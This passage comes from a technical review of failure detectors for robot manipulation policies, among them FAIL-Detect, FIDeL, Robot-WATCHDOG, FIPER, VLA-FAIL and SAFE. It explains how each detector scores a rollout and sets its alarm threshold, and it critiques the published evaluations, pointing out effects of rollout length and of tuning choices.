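A smaller share of alarms are correct when failures are rarer, and tests usually hide this effect because they contain more failures than normal operation. FAIL-Detect's towel-folding policy succeeded in 96% of 50 rollouts, but the team put all the failures into one 20-rollout test set to make the detection figures more reliable, which lowered the success rate in that set to 90%. In STAC's chair test, half of the rollouts were failures, and 8 of the 9 alarms were correct. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time would produce 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones in 1,000 rollouts.

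Lowering α would make a larger share of the alarms correct, but it requires a larger calibration set. For three quarters of the alarms on the can task to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.5%, assuming that the detector still caught 80% of the failures at the higher threshold. Guaranteeing that rate takes at least 199 successful rollouts, compared with the 10 to 23 used to set the thresholds on real robots.

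## 2025: detecting unfamiliar observations without failure data

Conformal calibration needs only successful rollouts, but the value functions and failure classifiers of previous years also needed failures or human interventions to learn their scores. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, a team mostly from the Toyota Research Institute removed this requirement with FAIL-Detect, which learns its score only from successful rollouts.

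### Why engineers stopped collecting failures

Policies fail in too many ways for a dataset to include every kind of failure. When one of the team's policies had to put a square nut on a peg, it sometimes never picked the nut up, sometimes dropped it early or late on the way, and sometimes left it tilted on the peg. A classifier trained on dropped nuts may not recognise a tilted one.

Collecting failures also takes time and can cause damage. One earlier classifier needed about 2,000 rollouts, roughly two hours of robot time, even though the robot could reset the scene by itself. A robot can't reset the scene after breaking a glass or spilling coffee. Ahmed and Begum avoid such damage by using simulated scenes, but someone has to build a simulation for every new scene.

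FAIL-Detect therefore treated failure detection as out-of-distribution detection over time. The demonstrations are all successes, so a rollout that goes wrong should at some point stop resembling them. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020) had already observed that much of the work on predicting failures in imitation learning amounts to recognising situations unlike the expert's.

### Nine scores for one detector

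FAIL-Detect computes a score at every policy call and raises an alarm when the score exceeds its conformal band. The team compared nine scores. Most use the policy's image features and joint readings from the last two time steps, and some use the planned action chunk. The team left out the full history to avoid overfitting to it.

| Score | Input | What makes it high |
|---|---|---|
| logpZO | observation | a flow network maps the observation far from typical noise |
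| lopO | observation | the same flow network assigns the observation a low probability |
| NatPN | observation | the network has little evidence for sorting the observation into one of 64 groups |
| DER | observation and chunk | the network has little evidence for its predicted range of actions |
| RND | observation and chunk | a trained network fails to match a frozen random one |
| CFM | observation | the path from the observation to noise is curved |
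| PCA-kmeans | observation | the features lie far from all familiar clusters |
| SPARC | chunk | the planned movement is jerky |
| STAC | batches of chunks | successive plans disagree |

The first six need a network of their own, which learns from the demonstrations. The last three need no extra network.

PCA-kmeans, the novelty check from Sirius-Fleet, is a simple way to measure unfamiliarity. Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses the image features from the demonstrations by keeping the directions in which they vary most. K-means sorts the compressed features into 64 clusters and computes the centre of each. At run time, the score is the distance from the current features to the nearest centre. A change of lighting can move the features as far as a dropped cup does, so the distance alone cannot distinguish the two.

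Random network distillation (RND) measures unfamiliarity by how well a network has learned an arbitrary function:

1. Give a network f_T random weights and freeze them.
2. Train a second network f to produce the same outputs as f_T on the observations O and action chunks A from the demonstrations.
3. At run time, compute the score ‖f_T(A, O) − f(A, O)‖².

The frozen network's outputs have no meaning but are always the same for a given input, so the second network can learn to match them wherever it has examples. If f_T outputs 0.30 for a familiar input and f outputs 0.31, the score is 0.0001. If they output −0.60 and 0.10 for an unfamiliar input, the score is 0.49.

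RND can also handle action multimodality in principle, because f can learn to match f_T on every plan in the demonstrations. The team left ensembles out of the comparison because they take a lot of computation and because an earlier study had found RND better at detecting unfamiliar data.

### How logpZO works

The team's own score, logpZO, uses a flow network that runs in the opposite direction from a flow policy, from data to noise. Training pairs each demonstrated observation O with a random noise vector Z of the same length and draws a straight line between them:

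O_s = O + s · (Z − O)

The network f sees a point O_s on this line and the position s, between 0 and 1, and learns to predict the direction Z − O. At run time it takes one step from the new observation and measures where it lands:

Z_O = O + f(O, 0)

score = ‖Z_O‖²

The team reasons that familiar observations land where Gaussian noise usually lies and unfamiliar ones land farther out. Gaussian noise has probability density proportional to exp(−‖Z‖² / 2), so a large squared norm means a low density. The older score lopO estimates the probability of the observation itself, which requires adding up how much the flow stretches or squeezes space along the whole path. This is difficult for long inputs such as these observations, which have 274 numbers in the nut task and 6,732 in one of the real tasks.

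Because logpZO takes only one step, its score is the network's squared error in reproducing the observation with its sign reversed. At s = 0 the network's input is the observation alone, which contains no information about the random Z. Since Z is zero on average, the best possible prediction is −O, which makes Z_O zero rather than a typical noise sample. Suppose the observation is a single number. For a familiar value of 0.8, the network might output −0.7, which gives a score of 0.01. For an unfamiliar value of 2.0, it might output −1.1, which gives 0.81.

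Following the path in many small steps would produce the Gaussian samples the team describes. One-step logpZO is closer to RND, since both scores measure how badly a network computes a simple fixed function on inputs it hasn't seen.

### A bumped camera and a crumpled towel

The simulated tests used four tasks: putting a nut on a peg, moving a can, assembling a tool frame, and passing a hammer between two arms. To create unfamiliar observations, the team raised one camera by 10 cm shortly after the rollout began, as if someone had bumped it. The flow policy's success rate fell from 98% to 84% on the can task, from 85% to 63% on the hammer task, and from 77% to 53% on the tool frame task. Most rollouts with the bumped camera still succeeded, so a detector that reacted only to the new view would have raised many false alarms.

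The tasks on a real two-armed robot were folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. In one test, a person pulled the towel away after the first fold. In others, the towel started crumpled next to a blue spatula absent from the demonstrations, or the robot had to wipe with a green towel after training on white and grey ones. The simulated tests with the bumped camera used 2,000 rollouts per task for the flow policies, while the real-robot tests used at most 50 per setting.

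The best score in each setting had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These averages are optimistic because they use whichever score turned out best in each setting, but an engineer has to choose one beforehand. A detector with a balanced accuracy of 76% that kept to its 5% false-alarm target would catch 57% of failures.

The team compared the scores on two accuracy measures in eight simulated settings with flow policies, 16 comparisons in all. logpZO came first in nine or ten of them (the paper gives both counts), STAC in four, RND in two and PCA-kmeans in none. On the real robot, where STAC was too slow to include, logpZO came first in seven of 12 comparisons.

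Half of these comparisons use weighted accuracy, and the way the team defines it favours detectors that raise many alarms. The formula is

β · TPR + (1 − β) · TNR

where β is the share of successful rollouts, TPR the true-positive rate and TNR the true-negative rate. The more often a policy succeeds, the more the measure depends on catching its few failures. On the can task, where 98% of ordinary rollouts succeed, a detector that flagged every rollout would score 0.98. logpZO was strongest on this measure, while RND did well on balanced accuracy, so logpZO's lead may come partly from flagging more rollouts.

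The real-robot results are also uncertain because some test sets contain very few failures. In one set with the green towel, only two of 20 rollouts failed, so missing one failure lowers balanced accuracy by 0.25.

The clearest advantage of the learned scores is speed. On an Nvidia A6000 graphics card, logpZO took 0.04 seconds per step on the nut task, while STAC took 1.45 seconds because it had to draw 256 action chunks. STAC would be too slow for a robot that calls its policy every 0.8 seconds.

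logpZO was among the three fastest scores to raise an alarm in seven of the eight simulated settings, and its average alarm came before a successful rollout would have ended. That is early enough to save time, but not necessarily early enough to prevent the failure. In the rollouts that the team illustrates, the score jumped when the nut slipped from the gripper, when both arms dropped the hammer and when an attempt to fold the towel failed. These alarms detect failures as they happen.

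### When a new scene sets off every alarm

Thresholds set from ordinary rollouts still worked after the simulated camera bump, but they did not work on the real robot. With the crumpled or green towel, most scores flagged so many successes as failures that the true-negative rate was low and sometimes close to zero.

The team's explanation is that even the successful rollouts in these scenes were often slow or jerky, and they suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. A supervisor might agree if the robot had to work quickly. But relabeling rollouts as failures after seeing which ones set off the alarm would lower the false-alarm rate by definition.

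Recalibrating in each new scene improved the results. For the crumpled towel, this took 17 successful rollouts. The policy succeeded in 58% of its attempts, so collecting 17 successes takes about 29 attempts and also produces about a dozen failures, which are some of the failure data that the method was meant to make unnecessary.

The team also noticed that the learned scores sometimes followed simple robot readings, such as whether the gripper was open, more than the camera images. A gripper that closes completely because the nut has slipped out is easy to detect this way, but a nut left tilted on its peg may not change any joint reading. A score that follows these readings would also react little to a bumped camera, which may partly explain why the simulated thresholds held up so well. The team suggests exploring networks that make better use of the images and scores that cover a longer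 stretch of the rollout.

### Asking whether a deviation matters

FAIL-Detect does not check whether an unfamiliar scene is a problem. FIDeL, which Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) introduced in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, includes this check. It looks for deviations from the demonstrations, then uses a vision-language model to check whether they threaten the task.

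Before deployment, FIDeL divides each demonstration image into patches and computes features for every patch. For each time step and patch, it stores the mean and standard deviation of the features over half of the demonstrations. The other half sets the thresholds. At run time:

1. FIDeL computes the patch features of the current image.
2. For each time step in memory, it finds the cheapest way to pair the current patches with the stored ones, a method known as optimal transport. The cost of a pair is the difference between its features.
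3. The time step with the lowest total cost becomes the reference, and that cost is the anomaly score.
4. Each patch has its own conformal threshold at the reference time. If enough patches exceed theirs, FIDeL flags the image.
5. The vision-language model receives a description of the task, the current image, a demonstration image from the reference time and a heat map of the unusual patches. It classifies the deviation as harmless or as a failure.

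Unlike FAIL-Detect's bands, FIDeL chooses its own reference time, so a robot that works more slowly than the demonstrators doesn't set off the alarm. But FIDeL can miss steps done in the wrong order, such as button presses, because each image on its own resembles some moment in a demonstration. For the same reason, it could miss a robot that stops in an ordinary pose.

For the tests, the team recorded BotFails, a dataset of ten household and industrial tasks in which a person steered the robot throughout. Some deviations in the dataset are harmless, such as a person walking through the background, and others are failures, such as a spilled cup. The team also used 20 rollouts of a learned soldering policy.

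FIDeL's anomaly score separated normal images from unusual ones better than the alternatives. Its AUROC on BotFails was 0.71, compared with 0.65 for logpZO and 0.58 for lopO. On the soldering task it was 0.87, compared with 0.83 for logpZO and 0.54 for STAC. These figures count harmless deviations as correct detections. Counting them as false alarms instead lowered the true-negative rate of FIDeL's detector without the vision-language model by 23 percentage points on the soldering task.

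Adding the vision-language model recovered part of this loss. The complete system caught 85.8% of the failure images and flagged 25.2% of the others, though the model wrongly classified a few failures as harmless. That false alarm rate is still high for a monitor that checks continuously. The model is also slow, so frequent false alarms from the patch detector would slow the whole system.

### Following objects instead of images

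Optimal transport ignores where a patch lies in the image, so a cup that has moved adds little to the transport distance. This avoids false alarms when the cup has moved only slightly, but it also means the detector can miss a cup in the wrong place. Robot-WATCHDOG, the same team's later detector, tracks the objects instead. A vision-language model marks the relevant objects in the first image, and a tracking model records the centres of those objects and the robot's gripper in every later image.

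Rolland and colleagues tested two scores on these tracks. Trajectory Projection and Correlation (TPC) needs no training. For each object, it measures the distance from the current position to the nearest path that the same kind of object took in the demonstrations, and scales it by how much the demonstrations differ from one another. Recent steps count most. It then adds a penalty for unusual relations between objects:

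penalty = Σ |ρ_ij − ρ̄_ij|, summed over all pairs of objects i and j

Here ρ_ij is the correlation between the two objects' movements in this rollout, and ρ̄_ij is its usual value in the demonstrations. If the plate normally moves with the gripper but stays behind this time, their correlation drops and the penalty rises.

The other score, GnnT, is the error of a neural network trained to predict the objects' next 15 positions from their last 20.

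The tests covered four BotFails tasks and two new ones, setting a table and sorting waste on a moving conveyor belt. The results table shows how often each detector flagged individual time steps. Steps with harmless deviations count as normal. All detectors used the same very permissive threshold settings, which partly explains the high false-alarm rates.

| Detector | Failure steps flagged, BotFails | Normal steps flagged, BotFails | Failure steps flagged, new tasks | Normal steps flagged, new tasks |
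|---|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| FIDeL | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| GnnT | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| TPC | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.09 |

TPC caught about as many failure steps as logpZO on the new tasks, with a quarter of the false alarms. FIDeL did much worse than in its own paper, and on one BotFails task it flagged nearly every step.

Including the relations between objects improved failure detection in one of the new tasks and worsened it in the other. Rolland and colleagues measured detection with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random alarms and 1 for perfect ones. In table setting, the coefficient was 0.78 with the paths alone and 0.89 with the correlation penalty added. In waste sorting, the penalty lowered it from 0.61 to 0.55, probably because most failures there involved a single object.

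The TPC paper also gives 0.33 as the best competing result on the new tasks after calibration, compared with 0.64 for TPC. But its appendix lists 0.63 for a simpler method that only compares the shape of each object's path with the demonstrated ones. That method couldn't run as a live monitor because it needs the length of the finished path, but its result suggests that much of the improvement comes from tracking objects at all.

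FIDeL and Robot-WATCHDOG both set their thresholds from held-out demonstrations. Calibrating on demonstrations caused many more false alarms for STAC. Tests on BotFails can't detect this problem because a person also controls the robot in the test recordings. FIDeL and Robot-WATCHDOG might therefore raise more false alarms when a learned policy controls the robot.

Robot-WATCHDOG takes about 30 milliseconds per image with TPC, which is fast enough for live use. In its first step, the vision-language model found and labelled all the objects correctly in 94.4% of 341 recordings. In the rest, the monitor would follow a wrong or incomplete set. The tracker ignores anything that isn't on the list of relevant objects, which prevents false alarms from clutter. But an unlisted object that blocks the robot's way would not affect the score until the robot or a listed object moved differently.

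The method also requires solid objects that keep their identity, so it can't monitor the towel-folding task in FAIL-Detect. Because it records only the centre of each object, a nut left tilted on its peg would look almost the same as one that sits flat.

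## 2025: separating harmless novelty from coming failure

FIDeL uses a vision-language model to decide whether an unfamiliar scene could make the task fail. FIPER, by Römer, Kobras and colleagues, uses the policy's own actions instead. It raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the sampled actions are disordered, so a new scene should not trigger an alarm if the policy still produces a clear plan.

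At each policy call, FIPER goes through four steps:

1. It scores how unfamiliar the observation is with random network distillation. The input is the policy's own compressed version of the camera images and joint readings, without the action chunk.
2. It draws a batch of 30 to 256 action chunks and measures their disorder with a score called action-chunk entropy (ACE).
3. It adds up each score over a sliding window, meaning a fixed number of the most recent calls, so that one odd image has little effect.
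4. It raises the alarm if both sums exceed their thresholds at the same call.

Training and calibration need only successful rollouts, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.

### Entropy instead of variance

To compute ACE, FIPER converts every sampled chunk into predicted gripper positions and takes one future step at a time. It divides each axis into bins whose width is a fixed fraction of the robot's usual range of motion. The bins of all axes together form cells. If p_c is the share of samples in cell c, the entropy of that step is

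E = − Σ_c p_c · log₂ p_c

The ACE score is the sum of E over all steps of the chunk.

In this example, positions lie on a single axis from −1 to +1, divided into ten bins of width 0.2. The table compares variance and entropy for three batches of samples. It gives entropy with the natural logarithm and in bits, the unit FIPER uses.

| Sampled positions | Variance | Entropy (natural log) | Entropy (bits) |
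|---|---|---|---|
| All at one point | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half close to −1, half close to +1 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Evenly spread over all ten bins | 0.33 | 2.30 | 3.32 |

In the second row, the policy can correctly pass the obstacle on either side, and in the third, it has no plan. Variance is three times as high in the second row as in the third, although the choice of side is harmless. Entropy is higher in the third row because it depends on how many bins the samples occupy, not on how far apart they are. When the policy settles on one side, entropy falls from 1 bit to 0, while STAC's distance rises.

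FIPER treats the steps separately to save computation. With 100 cells per step, a histogram of whole 16-step chunks would need 10³² cells, far more than any batch could fill. But the score then counts a single left-or-right choice once for every step where the two paths differ, up to 16 bits.

Entropy only partly solves the problem of several correct plans. Six equally common plans leading to six different cells give 2.58 bits, the same as actions scattered evenly over six neighbouring cells. If successful rollouts contain this much variety, the threshold rises to allow for it, and FIPER may miss failures. Römer, Kobras and colleagues list this among the method's limitations.

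The entropy is also zero if every sample follows the same wrong plan. In Cover Object, the robots release the blanket too early in nearly every rollout outside the demonstrated area. Their consistent actions could prevent an alarm, however unfamiliar the scene looks. The FIPER tests did not include this task.

### Results on five tasks

The tests used the sorting, T-block, pretzel and chair tasks, plus a simulated task in which a robot arm places one of three blocks on a target area. They included 1,500 simulated rollouts but only 40 real ones. Each figure below is an average over the five tasks and ten threshold settings, with target false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%. RND-A is an earlier method that applies random network distillation to the actions.

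| Method | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Balanced accuracy | Detection time | Timestep-wise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.61 | (0.09) | 0.57 |
| logpZO | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| RND-A | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| STAC | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| FIPER's novelty score alone | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| ACE alone | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
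| FIPER | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

FIPER has the best average accuracy and raises alarms earlier than logpZO and STAC, but it is not the best on every task. On the T-block task, for example, STAC has a timestep-wise accuracy of 0.58, compared with 0.55 for FIPER.

The results for single tasks show how much the novelty check adds to the entropy score.

| Task | Test rollouts | Successes flagged, ACE alone | Successes flagged, FIPER | Balanced accuracy, ACE alone | Balanced accuracy, FIPER |
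|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 400 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stacking | 800 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| T-block | 300 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Pretzel (real) | 20 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Chair (real) | 20 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

In simulation, the novelty check removed almost no false alarms. Nearly all of FIPER's advantage over ACE comes from the two real tasks, and most of that from the chair task, which had roughly ten successful rollouts. The evidence that an alarm should require both signs is therefore weak, though the idea is plausible.

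Römer, Kobras and colleagues also sorted the rollouts by outcome and by whether the scene had been changed. On average, both of FIPER's scores were higher for failures under ordinary conditions than for successes under changed ones. A detector needs this ordering to ignore harmless novelty. But a detector can score failures clearly higher on average and still perform badly, as PCA-kmeans did when it flagged 76% of the successes.

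### One alarm sign or two

An alarm that requires both signs can't have a higher false-alarm rate than either sign alone, so a conformal bound on one sign's rate also holds for the combination, unlike in Sentinel. Römer, Kobras and colleagues compared the two rules with three types of threshold. The conformal band and the constant threshold bound the false-alarm rate over a whole rollout, while the per-step threshold is computed separately for each call from the mean and spread of the calibration scores at that call.

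| Rule | Threshold | Failures flagged | Successes flagged | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs | Conformal band | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Both signs | Constant | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Both signs | Per step | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Either sign | Conformal band | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.58 | (0.08) |
| Either sign | Constant | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
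| Either sign | Per step | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.53 | (0.02) |

The team suggests the either-sign rule for robots whose failures could injure people, but even its best version flags more than half of the successes.

FIPER's headline results use both signs with the per-step threshold. This setup catches 91% of failures but also flags 35% of successes. For a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, 1,000 rollouts would produce 91 correct alarms and 315 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in four would be correct. The conformal band has the same balanced accuracy and would produce 72 correct alarms and 144 false ones, but much later.

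The per-step threshold comes with no guarantee for a whole rollout. The two conformal thresholds also flagged more successes than their targets allow, partly because many test scenes differed from the calibration scenes. Another reason may be that the team trained the novelty network on the same rollouts it used to set the threshold. The network fits those rollouts better than new ones, so the threshold comes out too low. On the real tasks, ten rollouts are enough to guarantee only the loosest of the ten target rates, 10%.

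The team also chose each method's window and threshold type by performance on the test rollouts. They tried windows of 1 to 50 calls and all three threshold types, then reported the combination with the highest timestep-wise accuracy across the five tasks. Every method benefited from this, but FIPER has two windows to adjust, which ended up at 25 and 50 calls, while the others have one. New rollouts would probably give lower figures for all the methods, and the ranking could change where the differences are small.

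### When a score measures duration

Because failures tend to run longer than successes, a summed score can detect them by their length alone. Suppose successes take at most 10 calls, failures run for 22, and the score is always 1. The running sum reaches at most 10 in a success, so calibration sets the threshold at 10. Every failure crosses it at call 11. This detector has a balanced accuracy of 1.00, a detection time of 0.50 and a timestep-wise accuracy of 0.75, although its score contains no information about the robot.

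With a sliding window of five calls, the sum never exceeds 5, so the useless score no longer predicts failure. Römer, Kobras and colleagues favour windows because they limit the effect of episode length. In their tests, running sums did best on tasks where failures lasted much longer than successes. Using only the latest score flagged most successes as failures, because a single unusual moment was enough to raise an alarm.

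However, FIPER's windows are so long that they often cover the whole rollout. A chair rollout has at most 22 calls, so both of FIPER's sums include every call so far, as STAC's does. On the T-block task, which has at most 38 calls, one of the two sums does. FIPER avoids mistaking long rollouts for failures mainly through its per-step threshold, which compares the sum at each call with the sums that successful rollouts had reached by the same call. Its chair alarms came after about 6 calls on average, and the average rollout lasted 8, so duration alone can't explain them.

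The length effect may also explain why STAC's results differ between two evaluations. Its balanced accuracy on the T-block task is above 90% in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* but 71% in the FIPER comparison, which uses rollouts recorded by the STAC team. In the FIPER comparison, STAC still flagged only 7% of the successes, but it caught 49% of the failures, compared with 95% in the original test.

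The two tests sum the distances differently. Agia, Sinha and colleagues added them up over the whole rollout, while Römer, Kobras and colleagues used a 15-call window, which removes most of the effect of length. They chose that window for its timestep-wise accuracy across all five tasks, so it favours early alarms and may not suit the T-block. They also averaged over several thresholds instead of using the 95th percentile. Part of STAC's original accuracy probably came from rollout length, but a long sum can also pick up slight, persistent inconsistency that a short window misses. Including a simple timer in the comparison would have helped separate the two explanations.

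### VLA-FAIL: two cheaper signals

Sampling dozens of action chunks at every call is too slow for a large VLA, so Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) use two signals in *VLA-FAIL* that need no extra action samples and no failure data.

The first signal measures how unusual the policy's internal features are. The team takes the features just before the layer that outputs the actions. These normally vary with the random starting noise, so the team computes them from one fixed noise sample. For each position s in the action chunk, it stores the mean μ_s and covariance matrix Σ_s of the features over the robot data used to fine-tune the VLA. The score is

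max over s of (f_s − μ_s)ᵀ Σ_s⁻¹ (f_s − μ_s)

where f_s is the current feature vector. This is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures deviations relative to their usual size. With a single feature, a deviation of 0.3 scores 9 if the standard deviation is 0.1, and 0.09 if it is 1.

The second signal, action chunk consistency (ACC), compares the overlapping parts of two successive chunks, as STAC does, but with one sample from each call. It divides the average difference by the distance the gripper will cover in the overlap. A mismatch of 1 centimetre therefore counts as 0.5 during a 2-centimetre movement and as 0.05 during a 20-centimetre one. The score is then smoothed:

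new value = 0.9 · old value + 0.1 · current mismatch

Smoothing filters out brief changes of plan but delays the alarm. If the mismatch jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the smoothed value takes seven calls to pass 0.5.

VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either the feature distance or ACC exceeds a constant threshold. The feature distance tends to react early, including when a robot repeats the same failed movement. ACC is better at detecting jerky motion.

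Seligmann and colleagues tested two VLAs, π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA, on six real tasks with about 80 rollouts each, and on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that adds disturbances to the LIBERO tasks. Their main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision (the share of alarms that are correct) against recall (the share of failures caught) over all thresholds. A random score gets an area equal to the share of failures in the test set, so the areas for different policies aren't directly comparable. The second measure is the area under the curve of detection time against precision, where a missed failure counts as 1 and lower is better. The real-task column is the mean of the 12 published results for the six tasks and two VLAs.

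| Method | Precision-recall, real tasks | Precision-recall, LIBERO-Plus, X-VLA | Precision-recall, LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 | Detection time, LIBERO-Plus, X-VLA | Detection time, LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Diffusion loss | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| STAC | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Feature distance | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
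| ACC | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| VLA-FAIL | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

ACC alone has a larger precision-recall area than the combination of ACC and feature distance in all three columns, although Seligmann and colleagues conclude that only the combination works well across tasks. Adding the feature distance led to earlier alarms for X-VLA but not for π0.5. The combination helps on some tasks where ACC is weak. On a task with drawers, for example, it raised the area for X-VLA from 0.83 to 0.91.

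STAC had a perfect score with X-VLA on LIBERO-Plus and the worst score of all with π0.5, so a signal that works for one policy may not work for another. ACC's strong results are surprising, since the two single samples it compares may follow different correct plans. Seligmann and colleagues suggest that ACC avoids some false alarms because it compares only the chunks the robot follows, while STAC's batches also include plans the robot never carries out.

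VLA-FAIL adds 1 millisecond to the 77 milliseconds π0.5 takes and 3 to the 136 X-VLA takes. The sampling methods were too slow to run live, so the team tested them on recorded rollouts. Like FIPER, VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction. Because either sign is enough to raise an alarm, each signal has to avoid reacting to harmless novelty on its own, and neither area under the curve measures how many successes in disturbed scenes trigger an alarm.

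### Comparing signals over the same number of steps

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Making two action heads agree*, measured how well duration alone identifies failures. They recorded 1,664 LIBERO-Plus rollouts and tested several signals on 851 of them, including 369 failures. Every failure ran to the 250-step limit, while successes ended earlier, so the number of elapsed steps separated the two with an AUROC of 0.997.

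The team preregistered its analysis of whole rollouts before noticing this problem. It then added a fairer comparison that uses only the first part of each rollout and leaves out successful rollouts that had already ended.

The strongest signal was the difference between the positions predicted by a policy's two output heads, one for joint angles and one for gripper positions. The other signals were ACE, random network distillation (RND) and a simple novelty score, the largest deviation of any input from its usual value.

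| Signal | AUROC, whole rollouts | First 50 steps | First 100 steps | First 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between heads | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| RND | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Largest input deviation | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| ACE | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Successes included | 482 | 482 | 312 | 48 |

RND looks useful on whole rollouts but is close to chance after 100 steps. A sliding window or a smoothed score doesn't fully prevent this gap, because a longer rollout has more chances to produce a high value.

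During the first 50 steps, ACE was higher in the successful rollout in 69% of the pairs, so an alarm based on it would have flagged mostly the wrong rollouts. Its high value at 150 steps comes from only 48 unusually slow successes. Disordered actions were not an early sign of failure in this test.

The same experiment checked whether having several correct plans causes false alarms. The team marked 31% of the time steps in successful test rollouts as having more than one plan in the demonstrations, and set each threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate. ACE flagged 5.2% of these steps and 5.6% of the others, so multiple plans did not raise its alarm rate. The difference between heads flagged 8.5% of the steps with multiple plans and 7.0% of the others, because the two heads can choose different correct plans. Trying to make the heads choose the same plan did not reduce the extra alarms.

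This is a weak test of ACE's main advantage, though, because only about 2% of samples from the two monitored heads followed the less common of the two plans. If the samples used for ACE were similarly one-sided, they contained little harmless variety that could have raised the entropy.

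## 2025 and 2026: failure predictors trained on a policy's internal features

FIPER and VLA-FAIL avoid failure data, but routine testing of a VLA already produces plenty of it. One VLA performs many tasks, and without extra training it succeeds on about 80–90% of familiar tasks but only 30–60% of new ones. New tasks are also normal for a VLA, so unfamiliarity is a poor warning sign. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) therefore trained one failure probe on successes and failures from many tasks and tested it on tasks absent from its training data.

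### One probe for many tasks

SAFE uses the features from the VLA's last layer, just before the model converts them into action tokens or a flow velocity. Gu and colleagues first plotted these features in two dimensions for π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens. Features from failed rollouts of different tasks fell in the same region, which they call the "failure zone". In one rollout, the features entered this region when the robot dropped a pot.

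The probe has only one or two layers, to keep it from memorizing the training tasks, and comes in two versions. SAFE-MLP scores each policy call separately and adds up the results:

s_t = p_1 + p_2 + … + p_t

Here p_t is a number between 0 and 1 that a small network computes from the features at call t. In training, each call of a failed rollout adds t − s_t to the loss, and each call of a successful rollout adds s_t. The loss is lowest when p_t is 1 throughout every failure and 0 throughout every success.

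SAFE-LSTM is a recurrent network that carries forward a summary of earlier calls and outputs a score s_t between 0 and 1. Each call adds −log s_t to the loss in a failed rollout and −log(1 − s_t) in a successful one. Like FAIL-Detect, both versions of SAFE use a conformal band from successful rollouts as the alarm threshold.

Gu and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0-FAST and π0 on LIBERO-10, holding out three of the ten tasks. They also tested a reproduction of π0 on SimplerEnv, which simulates real test scenes. The table gives the AUROC averaged over these four settings and three random task splits.

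| Method | Tasks in the training set | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Distance to nearest stored features (cosine) | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| logpZO | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Variance of ten sampled actions | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| RND | 0.75 | 0.66 |

SAFE's lead is small on familiar tasks and larger on held-out ones. An exception is π0 on held-out LIBERO tasks, where the variance of the sampled actions had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.73 for SAFE-MLP.

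The held-out tasks are the cleaner test because Gu and colleagues tuned the probe on validation rollouts from familiar tasks. They also used the successful rollouts from that set to calibrate the conformal band. Using the same data for tuning and calibration weakens the bound on false alarms, which does not apply to new tasks in any case.

### Labeling the steps of a failed rollout

If a robot picks up a carrot, carries it to a bowl and drops it beside the bowl at step 80 of 100, SAFE labels all 100 steps as failing, although the first 79 look like part of a successful attempt.

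SAFE-MLP's running sum makes this worse. For a failed rollout with three calls, the published loss rearranges to

3 · (1 − p_1) + 2 · (1 − p_2) + (1 − p_3)

The first call has three times the weight of the last call, although the first call is the least likely to show a mistake. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* describes SAFE-MLP's weights as increasing over time, so the version that paper tested may use a different loss.

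Hide-and-Seek also starts from one outcome label per rollout, but it lets training find the steps that distinguish failures from successes. A recurrent network gives each short window of steps a score between 0 and 1. Two losses shape these scores:

- Across rollouts, the highest score in a failure should exceed the highest score in a success by a margin of 1.0 (the value used for π0).
- Within a failed rollout, the steepest rise in the score marks the presumed start of the failure. The average score after it should exceed the average before it by a margin of 0.5.

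For example, a failed rollout might have the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, and a successful one might peak at 0.3. The loss across rollouts is 1.0 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5, so training pushes the failure's peak up and the success's peak down. The steepest rise in the failed rollout is at the fourth score. The scores before it average 0.13, and the scores from it onward average 0.70. These averages differ by more than 0.5, so the loss within the rollout is zero.

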